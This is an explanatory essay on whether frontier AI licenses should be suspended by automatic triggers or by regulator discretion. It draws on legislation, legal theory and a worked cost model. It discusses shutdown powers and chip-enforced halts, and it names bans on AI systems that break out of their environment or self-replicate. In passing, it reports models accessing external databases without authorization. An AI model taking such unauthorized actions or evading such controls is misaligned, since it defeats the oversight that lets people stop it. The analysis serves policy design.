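# Automatic Triggers or Regulator Discretion for Suspending Frontier AI Licenses

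## What suspending a frontier AI license would involve

A frontier AI license is a government permission that a developer would need before training, using or releasing one of the most capable AI models. Governments already license airlines, banks and drug makers, and have procedures for withdrawing those licenses. A law on AI licenses would need a procedure too, and there are two basic ways to write it. An automatic trigger is a condition fixed in advance by law, such as a test result or a number of accidents, that ends the permission when it is met, without anyone deciding whether to act in that case. Discretion is a regulator's power to decide in each case whether and how to act. Bounded discretion falls between the two, with the regulator deciding but the law requiring certain findings first, setting deadlines or allowing the decision to be reviewed.

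The choice between automatic triggers and regulator discretion is still largely hypothetical, because governments have hardly begun to license frontier AI. The limited evidence comes from bills, the US government's dealings with particular models in 2026, and older licensing systems in other industries.

### What the license would permit

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides frontier AI development into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. A government could require a license for any of them. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could also issue a single license before development starts and attach conditions to every later stage. Or it could require a license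 only at release, and make that license depend on how the developer trained the model.

The effect of a suspension depends on which of these licenses the developer loses. A developer that loses its training license has to halt the run, while one that loses its release license has to withdraw the model from customers but can keep using it internally. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper with contributors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, suggests that licensing release alone might be inadequate. Models can be stolen before release, and some may never go on general sale. Developers also use models internally and test them on a small scale first, which blurs the line between development and deployment. The paper cites US precedents for stepping in earlier. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most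 people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections.

Anderljung and colleagues note that a license can also cover either a company or an activity. Suspending a company's license could shut down every model it runs, including ones nobody has complained about, while suspending the license for one model leaves the rest in service.

Suspending a developer's license does not recall a model the developer has already uploaded in full, as Meta did with its Llama models, because anyone can download and modify copies. Even when a model stays on the developer's own servers, a suspension works only if the developer is able to carry it out. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 to address this. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026),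 the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

A licensing law must also specify which models it covers. Most proposals start from a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training. The alternative is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability usually defined by a test result. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, but dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and may go unnoticed until someone tests for them.

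### Suspension, revocation and fines

Suspension withdraws a developer's permission temporarily and leaves it a way to regain that permission. Revocation ends the license permanently, so the developer must apply again from the beginning. A fine leaves the license in force, so a rich enough company can pay and carry on. A company whose license is suspended or revoked cannot lawfully keep the model running, however much it is willing to spend.

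Anderljung and colleagues treat fines as the ordinary incentive to comply and reserve loss of market access for "particularly egregious" cases. Their example is a company that ignores the required standards and repeated instructions from the regulator, and repeatedly releases models that significantly help cybercriminals, causing billions of dollars in damage. They borrow the idea from finance, where European supervisors can revoke a bank's authorization under certain conditions.

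That very high bar makes sense for revocation as a punishment, but much less for suspension, which can be used to stop a model while someone finds out how dangerous it is. Smith thought it likely that many carefully tested models would still turn out to have unknown capabilities and vulnerabilities after release. The developer may have broken no rule in such a case, so a law that reserves suspension for misconduct would leave the regulator with no way to stop the model. If the law allows suspension as a precaution, the regulator will sometimes shut down a company that did everything asked of it.

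### What the proposals say about losing a license

Writers on AI licensing have given much more thought to how a developer gets a license than to how it loses one. Under Anderljung and colleagues' scheme, a developer would have its license "granted and sustained" for as long as it showed compliance with safety standards. The word "sustained" implies that a developer who stops complying no longer qualifies, but it leaves open whether the license would lapse automatically or a regulator would have to take it away.

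In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that, according to Smith, called for a licensing regime for advanced models. Smith himself writes that a developer would have to meet requirements to "maintain" its license, but he does not discuss what would happen if it failed to meet them.

The bill that followed two years later, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, postponed licensing. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Nobody could deploy an advanced system without doing both, and the penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended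 licensing requirements.

The bill contains no license to suspend, but its ban on deployment works much like an automatic trigger, since the law itself forbids deployment once a developer stops cooperating. Oddly, the ban depends on whether the developer takes part in the tests, so a developer whose model did terribly on them would still comply. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban does not cover internal use.

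Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, offers a more detailed scheme, modeled mainly on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. Any model that a developer plans to train above a large compute threshold would enter the process. The steps run as follows:

1. Before training, the regulator grants a Training Authorization, which records the model's details, a timeline, the safety and security measures, and estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress.
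2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a Certification Basis. The regulator lists each requirement for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets it.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions of legal deployment, along with instructions for continued safety.

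These documents would give a regulator definite grounds for suspension. A developer that broke a condition on its deployment card would have violated terms it knew in advance. Exceeding the capability estimates for a training run would be an equally natural reason to halt it. An automatic trigger could stop the run as soon as it passed the estimate, while a regulator with discretion could look at the results and then decide. Salvador acknowledges that a regulator might never see unsanctioned use inside the company, and that it is difficult to write requirements that are both specific enough to demonstrate and complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready.

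### Where the law stands in December 2026

No country appears to require frontier developers to hold a license of this kind. China comes closest. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before opening certain services to the public, but the rules don't cover internal research. The European Union's AI Act empowers the European Commission to order a general-purpose model off the market, but developers don't need a license to offer one.

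No US statute requires a license for frontier AI, but the executive branch has been doing something that resembles licensing. In July 2026, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had made that choice themselves until then. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. In August, the administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that it is unclear even which models it covers. Outsiders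 therefore cannot look up what would cause a developer to lose its permission or regain it.

California, New York and Illinois have gone further in statute, but with a different approach. Their laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as Bailey explains in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

- California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Center Forward (2026) lists its main duties: developers must publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and report incidents, and may not punish whistleblowers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the idea as letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify what they claim.
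- New York's RAISE Act applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. It combines incident reporting with an oversight office, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.
- Illinois added a requirement that an independent auditor review whether developers follow their own policies, as Fortune (2026) reported while the bill awaited the governor's signature.

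None of the three requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so the state has no permission to withdraw. California may change course. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed giving the state emergency shutdown authority, along with baseline safety standards and mandatory outside oversight, as Rubio-Licht reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026). The proposal is not yet law.

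Congress has not yet enacted any of its many AI bills. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three strongest texts, all of which came later: a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, a revised FRONTIER Act, and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. Only MONITOR would set up full licensing, requiring approval before release. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and create permits for work on "advanced" AI. The head of a new department would define "advanced" and could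 move the threshold as the technology advances, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

A power to block a model differs from a power to suspend a license when the government does nothing, though the two can look identical when used. SAFE and FRONTIER let a developer release its model unless an official intervenes, so delay favors release. MONITOR requires the developer to wait for approval, so delay keeps the model off the market.

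### The four decisions in any suspension

Whatever its legal form, a suspension involves four decisions: what condition triggers it, who determines that the condition is met, what happens then, and how the developer regains permission. Suppose a licensed model breaks into an outside company's computers during a security test. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say models have already accessed external databases without authorization. A law could settle each decision before such an incident or leave it open.

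| Decision | Fixed in advance | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| What condition matters | A third break-in within twelve months | A risk to the public that the regulator considers unacceptable |
| Who finds that it is met | A clerk who counts the entries in an incident register | The head of the agency, after weighing the evidence |
| What follows | The release license lapses that day | Anything from a warning letter to revocation |
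| How permission returns | The license revives when the model passes a named test | The agency restores it once satisfied that the danger is over |

A law that took every entry from the middle column would be as automatic as possible, and one that took every entry from the right column would be purely discretionary. In practice, legislators mix the two. The SAFE draft would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, which leaves both the condition and the finding to one official's judgment. The 2025 Hawley bill fixes the condition and the consequence, but someone must still decide whether a developer has failed to cooperate.

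A row that looks settled can also require judgment. If the law counts only "serious" break-ins, the clerk has to decide which ones are serious, and a developer facing its third will have every reason to dispute that decision. The last row is easy to overlook, but it can undo the others. If a license lapses on a fixed count but returns only when the agency is satisfied, the suspension begins automatically and the agency decides how long it lasts.

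## What the theory of rules and standards says

Lawyers and economists have studied the choice between triggers and discretion for decades as the choice between rules and standards, usually with speeding, pollution or tax in mind. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, as when they set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A police officer or judge settles the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, afterwards, when applying it to a particular driver.

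An automatic trigger is a kind of rule, and a regulator with discretion usually applies some kind of standard. But a precise rule can still leave discretion over enforcement, as when police officers let some speeders go, whereas an automatic trigger removes that discretion too. An argument for precise license conditions is therefore not enough to justify automatic suspension, because a regulator could hold developers to precise conditions and still decide each time whether a breach deserves a suspension.

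### Rules that hold even when they give the wrong answer

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer 1991) describes a rule as an "entrenched" generalization. Its example is a minimum driving age of sixteen. Lawmakers want responsible drivers and use age as a stand-in for responsibility. The stand-in is over-inclusive, because it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive, because it lets some reckless adults drive. Entrenchment means officials apply the age limit in those cases anyway. If an examiner could license any fifteen-year-old who seemed sensible, the age limit would be only a rule of thumb.

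Suppose a law suspends the license of any model that scores above 70% on a test of virology skills, and a harmless model scores 72% because the answers had leaked into its training data. If the regulator can lift the suspension whenever it thinks a model is harmless, the trigger isn't a rule in Schauer's sense, even if the statute calls it one. Anyone who wants an automatic trigger therefore has to accept some wrongful suspensions.

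Schauer allows for an intermediate approach, rule-sensitive particularism, in which the official makes the best decision in each case but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. A regulator working this way might still suspend the harmless model, reasoning that developers would take the next trigger less seriously if it made an exception to this one. Schauer places these approaches on a continuum, and most real licensing laws would probably fall somewhere along it.

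Schauer also notices that people are more comfortable with making exceptions to a rule than with extending it. A restaurant that admits a guide dog despite its "No dogs allowed" sign seems modest, while one that stretches the sign to exclude bears and pigs seems to be asserting more authority. By the same instinct, a regulator that waives a suspension looks restrained, and one that suspends a developer who tripped no trigger looks like it is overreaching. Schauer points out that the instinct depends on a prior view about whether wrongful action or wrongful inaction is worse. If the worse error with frontier AI is failing to stop a dangerous model, then a regulator that can waive triggers but can't go beyond them has the less important of the two powers.

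### The rule that grounded pilots at sixty

In 1959 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred pilots from flying for commercial airlines once they turned 60, which was in effect an automatic trigger for losing a permission. Diver (1983) uses this rule in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* to compare three ways of writing the same policy. He judges each by whether its words mean the same thing to everyone (transparency), whether people can apply it easily (accessibility), and whether it produces the intended results (congruence). The last column below adds an invented equivalent for AI.

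| Version of the pilot rule | Strength | Weakness | Equivalent for an AI license |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flying after the sixtieth birthday | Everyone knows what it means | Grounds healthy pilots and may miss unfit younger ones | Suspend any model that scores above 70% on a named test |
| No flying if the pilot poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Short, and close to what the FAA wants | People disagree about what is unreasonable | Suspend any model that poses an unreasonable risk to the public |
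| No flying if the pilot falls into a listed combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on | Objective, and perhaps accurate | Laborious to apply | Suspend according to a formula that combines test scores, security measures and number of users |

Diver doubts that any fourth version avoids these tradeoffs. Exempting "reasonably healthy" sixty-year-olds would make the rule vague again, while exempting those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes would be clear but have little to do with flying.

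The airline pilots' union fought the age limit in court and lost. Individual pilots asked for exemptions, and the FAA denied every petition without a hearing. The union then persuaded Congress to order a medical study. The panel conceded that no convincing medical evidence supported setting the limit at sixty, or at any other particular age, but it recommended keeping the rule because no available test could predict a pilot's decline well enough to replace the age limit.

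Diver agreed, cautiously. By the 1980s between 500 and 1,000 airline pilots were turning sixty each year, so individual hearings would have been expensive, and each test that cleared an older pilot carried some chance of a mistake that killed passengers. On the other side, each replacement cost an estimated $250,000 to train. He thought that complaining about a crude measure does no good until someone finds a better one. (Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007.)

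The age limit for pilots is a fairly good precedent for people who want triggers based on compute or test scores, which are also crude measures of danger. However, pilots cannot delay reaching the age limit the way developers can delay reaching a test score.

### What rules and standards cost

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the precision of law as an economic problem. Diver loosely based his own list of costs on theirs. He asks how precision affects:

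- **compliance**, since people obey more readily when they know what the law requires and officials can easily catch them
- **over- and under-inclusion**, since a precise rule misfires in cases its authors did not foresee, while officials misapply a vague one
- **the cost of making the rule**, including research and the work of getting legislators to agree
- **the cost of applying it**, including disputes and hearings

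In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) made the comparison that economists of law now use most. Rules typically take more work to create than standards, because lawmakers have to decide their content in advance. Standards typically take more work to use, because each person who wants to obey one has to figure out what it requires, and an adjudicator then has to do the same.

The choice therefore depends on how often people use the law. Suppose that writing a precise trigger costs $10 million and writing a vague standard costs $1 million, while each use costs $50,000 under the trigger and $350,000 under the standard. The trigger costs $9 million more to write but saves $300,000 per use, so it recovers the difference after 30 uses. Drivers use a speed limit that many times within minutes, but people may never use a law about rare and peculiar events that often, and most of the work of writing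 it will have gone into cases that never happened.

When cases vary widely, lawmakers must add more exceptions to a rule to get the right results, and each exception takes research. When conduct changes quickly, the rule starts to produce the wrong results, and Diver notes that society bears the losses until someone amends it. Cass Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* (1995) lists other problems, including that rules can lead officials to exercise discretion in secret. An official who finds a rule's result absurd may decline to record the fact that would trigger it, leaving no recorded decision for anyone to review.

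Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how complicated a law should be. An automatic trigger can be one number or forty pages of tables, and a regulator with discretion can consider one factor or everything. So the complaint that a single test score is too simple is not by itself a reason to prefer discretion, since the law could use a more complicated trigger.

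### How well license suspensions fit

Under the usual theory, a standard suits decisions that are rare, varied and subject to fast change, as suspensions of frontier AI licenses would be. Only a handful of companies train these models. Bank licensing involved many more decisions, about 120 formal applications a year in the 1970s, but Diver, who studied it, still thought that was too few to need precise criteria.

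Counting only suspensions understates how often people would use the law. Under Kaplow's approach, a developer's lawyers also use it when they work out whether the next training run would put the license at risk, which they would do for every major model and perhaps for every update. Even so, the frequency argument matters little here. It concerns drafting and legal costs, and saving a few million dollars is far less important than avoiding one bad decision that could allow billions of dollars in damage.

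Diver expects sensible policymakers to prefer "highly flexible or intricate" formulas when misclassifying a case would do serious harm. He gives the US Supreme Court's suspicion of rigid death penalty statutes as an example. On this view, high stakes are a reason to look at each case carefully, which may surprise advocates of automatic triggers.

But in a death penalty case, the Court fears acting wrongly. With AI, failing to act may be the worse error, and lawmakers can allow for that by setting a trigger low, much as engineers make smoke alarms sensitive enough to sometimes go off without a fire. This also causes more wrongful suspensions. A trigger also reduces delay, because lawmakers do most of the fact-finding and argument beforehand. Under a standard, that work comes after the danger has appeared, and the model may stay in service while it goes on.

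Diver gives two other reasons for vagueness that apply only partly to suspensions. He expects license criteria to be less precise than ordinary prohibitions, because officials use them to predict how an applicant will behave and hardly at all to change behavior. He also expects penalties to be less precise than the offenses they punish, because the right penalty varies so much with the circumstances. A suspension is partly a prediction about a model and often partly a penalty, so both points seem to favor discretion. Yet the prospect of losing a license surely affects what developers do, which gives lawmakers a reason to spell out the conditions. Diver also wants clear rules for violations that are easy to hide, which would include a company's unsanctioned internal use of a model.

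The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks in the United States, judged applications by vague factors such as a bank's earning prospects and the "convenience and needs" of the community. The Comptroller approved 18% of applications in 1967, 66% in 1973, 45% in 1977 and 88% in 1980. Some of this variation reflected economic conditions, and some reflected policy changes that applicants could not have predicted from the published criteria. A Senate committee complained that the process had exposed the office to charges of favoritism. Diver still defended it, because clear criteria would probably have let in some banks that went on to fail and kept out others that would have done well. Mistaken rejections also did less harm because applicants could reapply or seek a state license, whereas a suspended AI developer might have no alternative.

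Another reason to expect discretion in any AI licensing law is that it is easier to agree on, whether or not it works better. Diver observes that agreement gets harder as more people with different values help write a rule, so legislatures tend to prefer open-ended wording. Members of Congress can all vote against "unacceptable" risk without agreeing on a number. A vague suspension clause may therefore mean only that legislators ran out of time to settle on something more precise.

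### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to frontier AI. It compares high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know what developers ought to do.

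"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside parties watch closely how developers comply, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. It says the approach should probably become more rule-based over time, though lawmakers could write some requirements as rules from the start.

The recommendation depends on seven stated assumptions:

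- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still in their infancy.
- Developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

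Schuett and colleagues say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if these assumptions prove wrong. For instance, the case for waiting gets weaker as safety practices mature and scientists learn to measure the risks.

Schuett and colleagues write about the safety measures that developers must adopt, and their argument changes somewhat when applied to suspending a developer's license. The assumption that developers are the best inventors of safety practices matters less, because a suspension doesn't tell anyone how to build a safe model. The assumption about limited expertise matters more, and it counts against both triggers and discretion. A regulator that knows too little to write a good trigger may also know too little to judge an unfamiliar model over a weekend while the developer's experts insist that nothing is wrong. Schuett and colleagues answer that judging is the easier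 task and that the regulator should learn quickly. A legislature that doubts the regulator will ever get the money to do so has a reason to write more into the statute.

Poor understanding of the risks is a strong objection to a trigger based on a model's capabilities, since the threshold might be wrong within a year. It is a weak objection to suspending a developer that refuses to admit inspectors or misses a deadline for reporting an incident, because lawmakers can write that kind of trigger without knowing which capabilities are dangerous. The deployment ban in the 2025 testing bill already comes close to such a trigger.

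### A worked example

The theory gives reasons on both sides, so the answer depends on how large the various errors are. Nobody has these figures for frontier AI. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the considerations trade off.

Suppose that 5% of the cases that come up involve a real danger. Missing a danger costs 100 units and wrongly suspending a safe model costs 5. An automatic trigger catches 80% of the dangerous cases and wrongly fires on 10% of the safe ones. Its expected cost per case is:

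- missed dangers: 0.05 × 0.20 × 100 = 1.000
- wrongful suspensions: 0.95 × 0.10 × 5 = 0.475
- total: 1.475

A regulator who looks at each case does better, catching 90% of the dangers and wrongly suspending only 3% of the safe models. If the regulator always acts on what it finds, the expected cost is:

- missed dangers: 0.05 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.500
- wrongful suspensions: 0.95 × 0.03 × 5 = 0.1425
- total: 0.6425

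That is less than half the cost of the trigger. But regulators sometimes see grounds to act and do nothing, which is known as forbearance. Let *f* be the share of such cases in which the regulator fails to act. It now catches only 0.9 × (1 − *f*) of the dangers, and its wrongful suspensions shrink by the same factor. The cost becomes:

5 × [1 − 0.9(1 − *f*)] + 0.1425(1 − *f*) = 0.6425 + 4.3575*f*

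The 5 at the start is 0.05 × 100, the cost per case of missing every danger. As a check, a regulator who never acts has *f* = 1 and a cost of exactly 5. Discretion costs the same as the trigger when:

0.6425 + 4.3575*f* = 1.475, so *f* = 0.8325 / 4.3575 ≈ 0.19

Even when the regulator judges models clearly better than an automatic trigger does, discretion is the better choice only if the regulator fails to act in fewer than about 19% of the cases where it sees grounds for suspension.

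Now suppose developers learn to game the trigger by changing what the test measures without making the model safer, and the trigger's catch rate falls to 60%. The expected loss from missed dangers is then 0.05 × 0.40 × 100 = 2, which brings the total to 2.475. The break-even point rises to (2.475 − 0.6425) / 4.3575, or about 42%.

Delay, by contrast, lowers the break-even point. If the trigger is back at 80% and the regulator's delay allows 10 units of harm for every danger it catches, the cost of discretion rises by 0.05 × 0.9 × (1 − *f*) × 10 = 0.45(1 − *f*), to 1.0925 + 3.9075*f*. The break-even point falls to 0.3825 / 3.9075, or about 10%.

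The same method works for other assumptions:

| Assumptions | Cost of trigger | Cost of discretion | Break-even *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1.475 | 0.6425 + 4.3575*f* | 19% |
| Gaming cuts the trigger's catch rate to 60% | 2.475 | 0.6425 + 4.3575*f* | 42% |
| Delay costs 10 per danger caught | 1.475 | 1.0925 + 3.9075*f* | 10% |
| Both gaming and delay | 2.475 | 1.0925 + 3.9075*f* | 35% |
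| Only 1% of cases are dangerous | 0.695 | 0.2485 + 0.7515*f* | 59% |
| A missed danger costs 1,000 | 10.475 | 5.1425 + 44.8575*f* | 12% |

The last row bears on the common argument that catastrophic risk calls for automatic triggers. Making a missed danger ten times as harmful favors the trigger, but it only lowers the break-even point from 19% to 12%. However great the harm, the break-even point never falls below about 11%, because wrongful suspensions eventually hardly matter by comparison and the better system is the one that catches more dangers. A regulator that starts by catching 90% of dangers can lose one ninth of those catches before it drops to the trigger's 80%. So advocates of a trigger can't rely on catastrophic stakes alone, and also need to show that it would catch more dangers than a real regulator would.

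The row with 1% dangerous cases shows the opposite problem, with the trigger suspending about twelve safe models for every dangerous one. Even in the basic case, it suspends more than two safe models for every dangerous one. A trigger with that record would attract constant demands for exemptions, as the age limit for pilots did, and each exemption would bring back some of the discretion that the trigger was supposed to remove.

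The model leaves out the costs of drafting and applying the law, which probably matter little here. It also holds developers' behavior fixed apart from gaming, although a clear trigger might lead some of them to build safer AI models. The regulator in the model has only two options, but a real one could also restrict an AI model's use or demand another test. The model also leaves out the possibility of combining a trigger with regulator discretion.

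The most serious problem is that the model assumes every missed danger causes the same loss. Suppose one dangerous case in ten causes a loss of 910 units and the other nine cause 10 each, so that the average is still 100. Suppose also that the 910-unit cases involve the biggest developers, and that the regulator is never willing to suspend them but always acts against everyone else. It then fails to act in only about 6% of the cases where it sees grounds, well below 19%. Yet its expected loss is about 4.74, more than three times that of a trigger that catches 80% of both large and small dangers.

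Outsiders would find either pattern hard to detect. Suspensions are public, but when the regulator sees grounds for one and does nothing, people outside the agency may never find out.

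## The case for automatic triggers

The best argument for automatic triggers is that even an honest and competent regulator that fully intends to suspend dangerous models will often find good reasons not to when the time comes, and that developers will expect this and behave accordingly. A regulator might also fail to act because it is timid, understaffed or too close to the industry, but the argument doesn't depend on these failings.

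### Why a sincere promise may fail

Economists call the problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set it out in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which is mainly about economic policy but uses a flood plain as one of its simplest examples. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once families live there, a government that cares about them will protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Each of the government's choices is sensible at the time, but together they lead to the result it wanted to avoid, and a law against building there would have worked better.

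The same thing could happen with a frontier AI license:

1. Before a model's release, the regulator announces that it will suspend any model that turns out to help people make biological weapons. Nobody depends on the model yet, so a suspension would cost little, and the regulator means what it says.
2. The developer releases the model. Within a year millions of people use it, and hospitals, banks and software companies have built it into their own products.
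3. A test suggests that the model may be dangerous, but the evidence is ambiguous. A suspension would interrupt all those services on the first day, and everyone would know who ordered it. The attack it might prevent may never come, and if the regulator does suspend the model, nobody will ever learn whether it was right.
4. The regulator asks for more tests and leaves the model in service, which may well be the reasonable thing to do.
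5. The developer saw this coming. Before release it spent less on safety and more on attracting customers, since a large number of users is its best protection against suspension.

A comparison of error rates misses the last step, which changes how many dangerous models there are. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer that takes no special precautions has a 50% chance of releasing a model with a dangerous flaw. Once the flaw comes to light, the public loses an expected 50 units if the model stays in service, but 80 if the regulator suspends it, because so many people rely on it. A regulator choosing at that point leaves the model running. The developer knows this, so it skips a precaution that would cost 15 units, and the expected loss is 0.5 × 50 = 25.

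Now suppose the law suspends the license automatically, and the developer bears 60 of the 80 units. Without the precaution, its expected loss is 0.5 × 60 = 30, so it pays the 15 for the precaution. If the precaution always works, the total cost is 15 rather than 25, and no suspension takes place. The trigger gives the better result even though a suspension would do more harm than good.

Precautions sometimes fail. If a flaw still appears with probability *q*, the cost under the trigger is 15 + 80*q*, which is below 25 only if *q* is less than 12.5%. The commitment argument works best for dangers that developers can reliably prevent, such as theft of a poorly guarded model. It also works for misconduct, such as turning inspectors away. It's weaker for abilities that appear unexpectedly in a careful developer's model, because the threat of suspension prevents little and the public still bears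 the cost of the suspension.

A regulator could also hold firm to protect its reputation, as later economists pointed out about central banks. But a central bank can show its resolve at every meeting, while an AI regulator might face one serious case every few years, and the first could easily involve the industry's biggest company. The records of bank and nuclear regulators are probably the best evidence of how often officials give way.

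### Whether one breach should be enough

If the threat has to be certain, one question is whether a developer should lose its license after a single breach. This came up in 2023, when a critic objected online that Anderljung and colleagues' white paper reserved loss of market access for the worst offenders. The critic argued that, with catastrophe at stake, the government should not let even one instance of noncompliance happen, and that preventing it would take oversight of training runs.

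One of the paper's contributors replied that no regime achieves perfect compliance and that current models did not require it. The aim was to have a normal regulatory process running before much more dangerous models arrived. The critic accepted that perfect compliance is hard but still wanted a system in which a noncompliant developer could lose its license during a training run.

Making suspension and revocation separate penalties considerably narrows the disagreement. If every large developer will eventually break some requirement, a law that revokes licenses at the first breach will eventually revoke all of theirs. Officials who expect this will look for reasons not to record breaches. A law that suspends a training license until the developer fixes the problem is much easier to enforce consistently, so developers are more likely to believe it will be enforced. Legislators would still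 have to decide which breaches trigger suspension, since a late form is much less serious than a stolen model.

### How automatic the proposals are

The main proposals closest to this view all leave some decisions to people. The last two rows of the table describe computer chips that enforce limits themselves.

| Proposal | What starts a halt | Who or what determines that it has happened | What follows |
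|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | A capability that the company named in advance | The company | The company adds safeguards or pauses |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Crossing a limit that governments have yet to agree on | Left open | Left open, apart from a demand for robust enforcement |
| ControlAI's licenses | A prohibited capability | The regulator | The regulator may take away licenses |
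| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any one of six "precursor" traits | The new department or a court | Building, owning, funding or deploying the system is illegal |
| Chip ruleset | A test result or an amount of computation | The chip | The chip stops the training run |
| Chip license | The license runs out | The chip | The chip slows down or stops |

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a voluntary version of automatic triggers. A company commits in advance to having certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delaying development or release if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get it to do so. People who disagree about whether such a model is coming can still agree on what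 to do if it does.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites Meta's promise to "stop development", OpenAI's to "halt further development" and Anthropic's to pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outpaced its safeguards. According to the release, none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. The release is a political document, and although it lists alarming incidents, it doesn't show that any company crossed a threshold it had set for itself and continued anyway.

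Anthropic's policy is better evidence. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind, reasoning that if one careful developer paused while others kept going, the world might be less safe. This is close to what Kydland and Prescott would predict. The promise was easy to make in 2023 but had become hard to keep by 2026, and the company had a respectable argument for changing it. A statute would answer that argument within one country, since it would stop competitors too. It would not stop foreign ones, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Casar acknowledged some people object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

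The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments for such an agreement by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed the call. Its suggested limits include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that can copy themselves without human authorization. With less than a month left, no such agreement appears to exist. A red line is only a condition, so even a signed agreement would create automatic triggers only once national laws attached a consequence and specified how to tell that a model had crossed the line.

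ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, has a proposal much closer to a full licensing law. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* calls for three kinds of license:

- **a training license** for any model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train
- **a compute license** for data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second
- **an application license** for developers who build products on a licensed model

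A data center at the compute threshold would need about three years at full capacity to reach the training threshold, so the regulator would know about a facility long before it could finish a large run alone. The regulator would also enforce prohibitions on building four kinds of AI system, even below the thresholds: those that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, those that lack a convincing argument for their safety, those that can break out of their environment, and those that improve other AI systems.

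Under ControlAI's proposal, the regulator is "empowered" to take away the licenses of a developer that breaks a prohibition, but it could also decline to, so the prohibitions are not automatic triggers. The prohibition on breakout also depends on judgment, because it covers even authorized access to outside systems if the regulator considers the extent of that access unsafe. The only step the proposal calls automatic is the approval of applications that add no significant capabilities.

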